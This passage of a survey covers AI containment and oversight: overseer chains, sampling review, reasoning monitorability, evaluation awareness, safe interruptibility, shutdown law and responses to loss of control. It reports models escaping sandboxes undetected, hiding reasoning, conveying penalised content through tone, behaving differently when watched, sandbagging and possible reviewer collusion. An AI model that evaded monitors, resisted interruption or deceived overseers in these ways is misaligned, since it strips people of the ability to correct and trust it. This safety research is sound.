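A chain doesn't help if the game gives the Guard no advantage. In such a game, a single Guard has a 9% chance against a system 400 points stronger. If the gap is split into two links of 200 points, each link has a 24% chance of succeeding, and the chance that both succeed is about 6%. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of links, so developers can't improve on them by adding more.

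The calculation also treats the links as independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If an early overseer approves a system that is secretly misaligned, that system then judges its successor, and every later link is in doubt. Developers would also have to repeat the process as AI improves. If each new generation's chain had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that none had failed would drop below half by the seventh generation.

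### Too many actions and too little time

Even an overseer that recognises every harmful action, including ones no human would have thought of, has to look at the action and respond before the damage is done. Carlsmith calls the first difficulty oversight scarcity and the second oversight latency.

Review capacity is scarce, so checking everything is impractical. If the battery laboratory reviews one in ten of its agent's actions at random, each action has a 90% chance of escaping review. A leak might take three actions: opening the unpublished results, copying them into a new file and uploading the file to a public website. All three would escape review with probability 0.9^3, or about 73%. For a harmful plan of twenty actions, the probability falls to 0.9^20, or about 12%. Random checks therefore catch long plans fairly well but often miss short ones. To bring the chance of missing the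 three-action leak below 5%, the laboratory would have to review about 63% of the agent's actions.

That assumes the reviewer notices every bad action they look at. A reviewer who notices only half of them would miss the three-action plan about 86% of the time.

The laboratory can do better by choosing what to review. It could check every upload and ignore most of the papers the agent opens, because leaked information has to leave the laboratory somehow. The payment guard can check every request, since adding two numbers takes little computation. Judging whether a summary is slanted takes far more work. Carlsmith expects that trusted AI reviewers, which are cheaper and faster than people, would make the scarcity of review largely a matter of paying for enough computing power.

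Delay is a problem even when somebody reviews every action. If the laboratory's staff read the agent's log each evening, an agent that acts every ten seconds can finish the three-action leak in half a minute, hours before they discover it. AISI had to deal with this problem after agents in one of its own security tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before the institute resumed most of its testing.

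Reviewers can avoid falling behind an agent by approving each action before it happens, but this gives up much of the speed that makes agents useful. Prior approval makes sense for an upload, which nobody can reliably undo, but much less sense for opening a paper.

Oversight becomes harder if the only reviewer capable enough is another copy of the model under review. That copy might share the model's goals and approve its bad actions. Developers can plant harmful actions to see whether the reviewer reports them, and Carlsmith thinks such methods could help with weaker systems. But he calls relying on them for a superintelligence "extremely dicey", because it might find ways to collude that people had not anticipated.

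### Why readable reasoning matters

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can have another model read it. This helps because a harmful purpose may show in the reasoning before it shows in any action. For example, an agent that opens a set of results, copies them and uploads a file could be making an ordinary backup. If its reasoning mentioned getting the data to a competitor, that would reveal the plan at the first step, in time to stop it.

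Written reasoning is useful evidence partly because models need it to solve long problems, since they can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word. If a model can do more of this work without writing it down, a monitor has less evidence to read.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take about 6 minutes.

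The increase from six minutes to 40 is large, but secretly planning a leak is a different task from solving a mathematics problem. The tests show that models can do more hidden reasoning, but they don't show that models use it to deceive anyone.

AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

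Training could also make a model's reasoning less honest. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model whose training penalised any mention of nationality learned to convey it through tone instead. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may similarly teach it to express them less openly. It is safer to use the reasoning to detect problems but keep it out of the reward.

Monitors can fall back on watching actions alone, but this also seems to be getting harder. AISI directed models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor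 also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results are much better for oversight than the 45% alone suggests, but the increase from earlier models is still a bad sign.

### Models that suspect a test

Oversight includes auditing a model before release, watching an agent at work, and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, covers all three. Audits are less informative if the model can tell them apart from real use.

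In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes do behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. This makes good behaviour in an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, just as sandbagging makes a low score weak evidence of low ability.

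Researchers know about these suspicions largely because models write them down. If future models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, they could report fewer suspicions while having just as many. A fall in the reported rate would be reassuring only if researchers had another way to look inside the model.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work. This should help, but a more capable model will be better at spotting any remaining differences between the tests and real use.

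### Agents that accept interruption

An overseer who spots a problem still has to stop the agent. An agent that learns from rewards may learn to resist, because it earns nothing while it is off. It does better by disabling its off switch if it expects its future rewards to be positive, and by switching itself off if it expects them to be negative.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a partial solution called safe interruptibility. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. The operator interrupts the agent by temporarily overriding its choice of action, rather than by freezing it. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm.

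A laboratory robot might earn 10 points for fetching a sample from the cold store and 6 for sorting samples at its bench. Staff turn it back from the cold store half the time, and it then earns nothing for the trip. A method that learns the average result of what the robot actually does values the trip at about 5 points, so the robot starts to stay at its bench. The staff have accidentally taught it to avoid the place where they interrupt it. Q-learning instead values each position by the best action available there, whether or not the robot was free to take it. It still values the trip at 10 points, so the robot keeps setting out and keeps letting the staff turn it back.

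*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the work to several agents learning together, explains that, formally, an agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns under interruption eventually becomes as good as the best possible behaviour. Interruptions can't be fully reliable at first, because the agent needs to learn, but they can become so over time. Q-learning meets the definition if the agent explores enough.

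This result covers learning from past interruptions, but not an agent that understands what a switch does and plans around it. Such an agent could work out that being off would stop it from reaching its goal, even if nobody had ever interrupted it. The result also doesn't automatically apply to today's language models. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the switch, so it might break the switch by accident while doing something else.

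### Shutting down a distributed system

A popular language model is harder to turn off than a single robot that somebody can unplug, because the model runs as thousands of copies in many data centres, and hospitals or banks may depend on some of them. If the model's parameters are public, or if a thief or the model itself has copied them, the developer can't turn off every copy.

California has been considering whether the state should be able to force a shutdown. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to build in a way to shut them down, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After the escapes of 2026, Newsom revived the idea in a September executive order, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff, along with independent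 audits, but did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The experts' recommendations came out in November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut their models down. None of this is law yet, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on shutdown authority.

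A legal power to order a shutdown would help when a company can stop its AI but doesn't want to, but not when copies are running on computers the company doesn't control. The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown may therefore be the most useful part, because developers would have to find out in advance which copies they can't reach and which services would fail.

### Responding after control is lost

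If an AI is operating outside anyone's control, responders have to target what it needs to keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists these needs as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power, and proposes different responses to accidents and to hostile systems.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as when trading agents react to one another too fast for people to intervene. These are automatic cut-offs that governments and companies install beforehand, like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash. They work because the problem stops once the agents can no longer affect one another, and the operators can then restart the system.

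A hostile AI would adapt to the response, so Gruetzemacher recommends planned steps of increasing severity. Responders would first isolate the affected machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cut electrical power. Cutting power could kill many people, including those on life support, and would make sense only to prevent something worse. Responders would also have to remove the AI before restoring anything, because it might have left dormant copies on other devices. If some of those devices were abroad, responders would need help from other governments or would have to act without permission.

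Gruetzemacher therefore emphasises preparation. Backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials would be more willing to order one in time. Engineers could also build controls that rely on physical and mathematical limits instead of on outsmarting the AI. Examples include hardware that won't run an autonomous system without cryptographic authorisation, and physical switches at power stations that only people can operate. These controls are more promising than trying to predict a superintelligence's next move, provided somebody installs them before an emergency and the AI can't persuade the people in charge to misuse them.

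The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm its cause, although the choice of response depends on both. If officials mistook a hostile AI for a malfunction, they might trip a circuit breaker, see the trouble stop, and switch the AI back on.

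## How do the main typologies classify and rank these options?

Bostrom sorts these methods into capability control and motivation selection. Other writers sort them by where a limit sits, what a developer can argue from it, how strong a guarantee it gives, or when someone applies it. Most think containment is useful for AI systems around today's level, and few would rely on it alone for a superintelligence. Some of their apparent disagreements arise because they ask different questions, but others are real, such as whether anyone can measure dangerous abilities well enough to rely on the results.

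### Where the limit sits

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts proposals, most of which predate Bostrom's book, by what would have to change. Societal action changes laws, institutions or people themselves, for example by improving human intelligence. External constraints restrict an AI from outside, as a box does. Internal constraints are part of the AI's design, such as its goals. An oracle counts as internal because its design limits it to answering questions, and a worldwide limit on computer hardware counts as societal.

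They report an apparent consensus that external constraints might buy time with less advanced AI but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones". They are slightly more favourable to boxing themselves, as a first line of defence. A team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, but the AI might still be weak enough for a box to contain it. Cheap, ready-made confinement software would help such a team, and even people who doubted the danger might use it.

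They also warn that researchers might run a basic box and feel they had done their duty. The escapes of 2026 support this warning, since OpenAI relied on sandboxes that its agents could escape. Another weakness is that external constraints solve the general problem only if every successful project uses them, and each owner has a reason to loosen them because a freer AI is more useful.

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favour boxing, oracles, regulation, human enhancement, and goals that make an AI easier to control. For the long term, they prefer AI that learns human values. They see human-like designs as a less reliable alternative that may be easier to build. They reject hardware limits and outright bans as unworkable, because nobody has ever permanently given up a general-purpose technology like AI.

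Carlsmith starts from an AI's choice between cooperating and going rogue, which depends on its motives and its options. Developers can influence the options by restricting the rogue ones or by making cooperation more rewarding. Bostrom's incentive methods, such as the reward tokens, make cooperation more rewarding. Developers can restrict rogue options by limiting the AI's capabilities or by controlling its environment through oversight and hardening. Carlsmith also separates the local environment, such as a company's servers, from the rest of the world. A sandbox hardens the local environment, while monitoring computer use worldwide for signs of rogue AI would be oversight of the broader environment.

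Oversight has one advantage over hardening in this scheme, which is that a reviewer only has to recognise a harmful action as it happens, whereas the builder of a sandbox has to foresee every way out. But both are vulnerable to what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies, plans that people could not have thought of or could not recognise as harmful. He therefore expects restrictions to work best on earlier, weaker AI, which could then help people make its successors safe. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of shaping AI motives by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

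Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the model from the system around it, proposing two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model not to pursue misaligned goals. The second assumes that this has failed and treats the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might guard against a dishonest employee. It relies on monitoring and access control, which limits what the AI can reach.

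Oversight belongs to both lines of defence, because developers can use it to train the model and later to catch it misbehaving. Shah and colleagues do not rank the two lines. They plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. Their plan depends on capability growing without large sudden jumps, so that developers can test each safeguard before they need a stronger one.

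The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for losing control (capability, propensity and opportunity), which can also be used to classify safeguards by the condition they remove. Containment removes opportunity. In principle, removing any one of the three would be enough to prevent loss of control. This classification does not rank the safeguards.

### What a developer can argue

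Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, begin with the decision to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and six British industries already use them. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
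- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The AI might be able to cause a catastrophe if it were free, but the measures around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says the diamond is safe. AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers say that the system is safe.

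Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in this order as AI becomes more powerful. The inability argument fails first, because an AI that could do half of all cognitive work could probably also do something dangerous, such as copying itself across the internet and earning money to keep running.

Control fails when the AI can devise escape plans that the developer's own testers would never think of, even though the testers know the defences, can try repeatedly and can use AI to help them. Developers then have to show that the AI is trustworthy. Eventually the systems may become too complex for people to judge, and people would have to defer to AI advisers. This step depends on the previous one, because somebody must first establish that the advisers are trustworthy.

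The order is a forecast, and each stage will arrive at different times for different harms. For hacking, the inability argument had failed by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The same model might still have been unable to cause other kinds of catastrophe.

Clymer and colleagues also rate individual arguments on practicality, maximum strength and scalability. Practicality is high if a leading company could implement the method within a year without fundamental research. Maximum strength is high if the argument could make the risk acceptable without other arguments. Scalability is moderate if the argument works for AI that can do at least half, by economic value, of the cognitive tasks in a top-ten economy, and strong if it works for AI whose output people cannot reliably evaluate.

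| Argument | Category | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inability | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Isolation | Control | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Monitoring by other AI models | Control | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Reading the AI's written reasoning | Control | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Control | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
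| Decoding the AI's internal processing | Control | Weak | Strong | Strong |

No argument gets full marks. In this table, the ones that developers could use soonest tend to scale worst.

Isolation gets a low rating for scalability because it makes an AI less useful, not because a powerful AI would necessarily escape. Clymer and colleagues reason that an isolated AI cannot do half of all cognitive work, since most of that work requires contact with the world. (They rate isolation "moderate" in an appendix heading, but this reasoning fits the "weak" in their summary.) A well-built box might hold a powerful AI, but its owner would have little reason to keep one there.

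An isolation argument has to establish that the AI can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and that it cannot cause the unacceptable outcome through those channels. For the battery laboratory, a secure sandbox would help establish the first claim but not the second, because the slanted Friday summary goes out through an intended channel.

Arguments of moderate strength can be sufficient when combined. Suppose regulators will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing, and there is a 5% chance that the AI would exploit the failure to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.05%, which is below the limit, although neither safeguard would be enough alone. As with nested barriers, the real figure would be higher if the two failures tended to occur together.

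### How strong a guarantee it gives

Moon and Varshney classify methods by where they act, on the AI or on the software around it (the container), and by how strong a guarantee they can give. The guarantees have three levels:

- An **empirical** guarantee covers the cases that people have tested.
- A **distributional** guarantee covers a specified range of inputs, with their probabilities.
- A **universal** guarantee covers every action the AI could request.

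On this scale, attacking a model to find its flaws and reading its reasoning both give an empirical guarantee. Training a model to behave well can give a distributional guarantee if the training's assumptions hold. Ordinary sandboxes get the lowest rating because people audit them without proving that they work. Moon and Varshney's own method, containment verification, gets the highest rating.

This ranking measures how many possible attacks a guarantee covers, not how much harm it prevents. A proof that an agent can't spend more than $100 a day through a guard is universal, but it does nothing about leaks. An ordinary sandbox with no network connection might prevent far more harm despite its weaker guarantee. Moon and Varshney recommend using both, with the sandbox underneath the verified software.

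Their low rating for sandboxes also reflects how engineers build most of them today. The seL4 kernel shows that engineers can prove important properties of the lower layers too. A sandbox running on a verified kernel would deserve a higher rating, at least for the properties the proof covers.

### When somebody applies it

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research by stage into three areas: risk assessment, to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is; development, to build a trustworthy system; and control, to monitor the system and intervene after people start using it. It treats these as layers of defence that work together, so it does not rank one above the others.

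In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, societal resilience, which had previously been part of control. They made the change because a growing number of incidents showed that trying to prevent harm was not enough. They classify sandboxing as development, because engineers design the sandbox before release, and real-time monitoring of the same agent as control. Their companion report on agents similarly places least privilege under design and development, and interruptibility and human oversight under operation.

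Classifying methods by stage helps a funder or manager decide who should do the work, but it is less useful for understanding what a method depends on. For example, Bengio and colleagues put sandboxing and training-data filtering in the same broad area, although sandboxing limits what an agent can reach and filtering limits what it knows.

Other surveys sort the field by goal. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong et al., 2024) divides it into Trustworthy AI, which works reliably and securely; Responsible AI, which is fair, transparent and accountable; and Ecosystemic Safe AI, which prevents misuse and wider harm to society. A sandbox could serve the first goal by protecting the agent from attack, or the third by preventing its misuse. Because the categories describe goals, readers can't use them to determine which method is best.

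### Limits for policymakers and companies

Governments often look for a capability level at which to require extra safeguards. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue in their playbook for policymakers that such thresholds can't yet be used to guard against loss of control. Experts don't agree on which capabilities an AI would need, which smaller skills make up each capability, or how much of each would be dangerous. Several moderate abilities might also combine to cause a disaster that no single threshold would catch.

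Companies' own thresholds differ. For AI research, Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind set one at AI that had substantially sped up AI progress. A model could reach one threshold well before the other, and neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control.

Stix and colleagues therefore recommend three kinds of limits on how people use an AI: limits on its deployment context (the task and its setting), its affordances (the resources through which it can affect the world), and its permissions (the actions it may take with those resources). The battery laboratory's agent works on literature reviews, which is a safer context than running a power station. Its mail program is an affordance, and the rule that it may write only to team members limits its permissions. They would rule out some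 uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

Policymakers can apply these limits now without agreeing on a theory of dangerous capabilities. But the limits don't remove the need to measure capability, because whether a sandbox will hold depends partly on how good the agent is at hacking. Stix and colleagues also expect the limits to weaken over time, because businesses and armed forces will gain more by giving AI wider access, and because advanced AI might persuade people to grant that access or find its own way around the restrictions.

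They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could obtain, the capabilities and access to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger completely. People would then have to maintain several layers of defence indefinitely.

The word "containment" has a narrower meaning in a major study of companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They sort safeguards into these types:

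- **Containment measures** stop people from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself out.
- **Deployment measures** prevent misuse, for example by filtering requests.
- **Assurance processes** provide positive evidence of safety when the other measures are not enough, particularly against loss of control.

Scores for containment measures ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages on its security systems. Assurance processes were the weakest part, with a median score of 6% and a high of 30%. No company proved that its containment or deployment measures would meet its own thresholds.

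A company could therefore score well on containment without describing how it limits what its agents can do. The scheme counts a sandbox that stops an agent from copying out its own parameters, but has no obvious place for one that stops the agent from leaking a customer's files. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The study came before OpenAI tightened its sandboxes in 2026.

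### One sandboxed agent in every scheme

Suppose the battery laboratory runs its agent's code in a sandbox with no network access. The table shows how each scheme's definitions would classify that sandbox, even where the scheme doesn't discuss this exact case.

| Typology | Basis of the division | Where the sandbox goes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Ability to cause harm, or motives | Boxing, under capability control in Bostrom's sense | Useful as a temporary measure |
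| Sotala and Yampolskiy | What has to change | External constraint | A first line of defence, but unsafe to rely on against superintelligence |
| Clymer and colleagues | Reason for believing a system is safe | Control, as isolation | Practical and potentially strong, but too restrictive for AI that does most cognitive work |
| Carlsmith | What determines an AI's options | Hardening of the local environment | Most promising for weaker AI; holding a superintelligence would take trusted superhuman help |
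| Moon and Varshney | Where a method acts and how much it guarantees | Container, with an empirical guarantee | Worth using beneath verified software |
| Shah and colleagues | Model or surrounding system | System level | A second line of defence in case training fails |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Conditions for losing control | Removes the opportunity | Enough in principle if it removes every opportunity |
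| Bengio and colleagues | Stage of work | Development | A research priority for containing agents' mistakes |
| Chen and colleagues | Quality that people want | Trustworthy or Ecosystemic Safe AI, depending on its purpose | The categories don't rank methods |
| Stix and colleagues | How people use the AI | Limit on affordances | Usable now, but likely to weaken under pressure |
| Stelling and colleagues | Type of safeguard in a company's policy | Containment only if it protects the model itself | Companies' containment scores range from 0% to 74% |

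### Where the questions differ

Clymer and colleagues rate isolation as potentially strong, while Moon and Varshney give sandboxes their lowest rating. Both ratings can be right because they use different criteria. If skilled testers attacked a laboratory's sandbox for a year and never got out, regulators might reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable, which is what Clymer and colleagues mean by strength. But the testers could have missed an attack, so the guarantee would still be empirical, the kind that Moon and Varshney rate lowest.

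The typologies also classify the removal of dangerous knowledge differently. Carlsmith treats it as capability control, and Shah and colleagues list it among changes to the model that prevent misuse. Clymer and colleagues classify it as control, alongside isolation, because they expect developers to keep checking whether the AI has relearned the knowledge and to reset it if it has. They use "inability" only for an AI that would be harmless without any such measures.

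The term "control" is especially confusing. Clymer and colleagues include the sandbox in it, whereas the Singapore scheme places the sandbox under development and starts control after deployment. A government that required companies to spend more on "control" would have to specify which meaning it intended.

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee holds for any AI, but it covers only the actions that pass through one piece of software. It therefore need not contradict the older view that external constraints are useless against superintelligence. That view is about whether people could keep a superintelligence confined at all, including by resisting its arguments. For example, a payment guard could enforce its limit perfectly while the AI persuaded an employee to spend the money.

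### Where the writers judge the evidence differently

Researchers disagree about how well dangerous capabilities can be measured. Clymer and colleagues think tests for these capabilities can provide strong evidence if the AI falls well short of the dangerous level, while Stix and colleagues think nobody yet knows where that level is for loss of control. The disagreement partly reflects the type of harm, since it is easier to list the skills needed for a particular cyberattack than every way an AI might escape human control.

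On loss of control, Stix and colleagues seem to have the better case. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind called its own thresholds for misalignment "exploratory" and did not say how much of that risk it would accept. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, makes the tests even less reliable. For a policymaker who accepts this, the practical starting point is control, the second of Clymer and colleagues' four arguments, because the first, inability to cause a catastrophe, is too hard to establish.

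The writers also disagree about removing knowledge from models. Clymer and colleagues rated its practicality as moderate in 2024, but a year later Shah and colleagues called unlearning "elusive" and warned that it might damage useful abilities too much. Later experiments on unlearning support Shah and colleagues. Filtering the training data has worked better, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release. Clymer and colleagues were right to doubt the maximum strength of either method, because an AI can persuade people to help it without knowing any particular dangerous fact.

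Shah and colleagues chose methods that developers could quickly add to existing training, partly because they doubted that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time. Moon and Varshney's AI-written proofs weaken that doubt for software boundaries, but so far they cover only a very small framework.

The largest disagreement is about containing a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a consensus that rules out partial success. Carlsmith thinks even an imperfect barrier could help, because an AI that is less likely to succeed has less reason to try. Shah and colleagues postpone the problem and hope to learn from each generation of AI before the next arrives.

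Carlsmith's position seems more accurate than simply calling these options "useless", since some barriers don't depend on understanding the AI's plans. But he says fully containing a superintelligence would require help from trusted superhuman AI, which is a demanding condition because developers may be unable to tell whether their best AI is trustworthy. Nobody can test this directly until much stronger systems exist, so for now the dispute depends on how far people expect today's results to extend.
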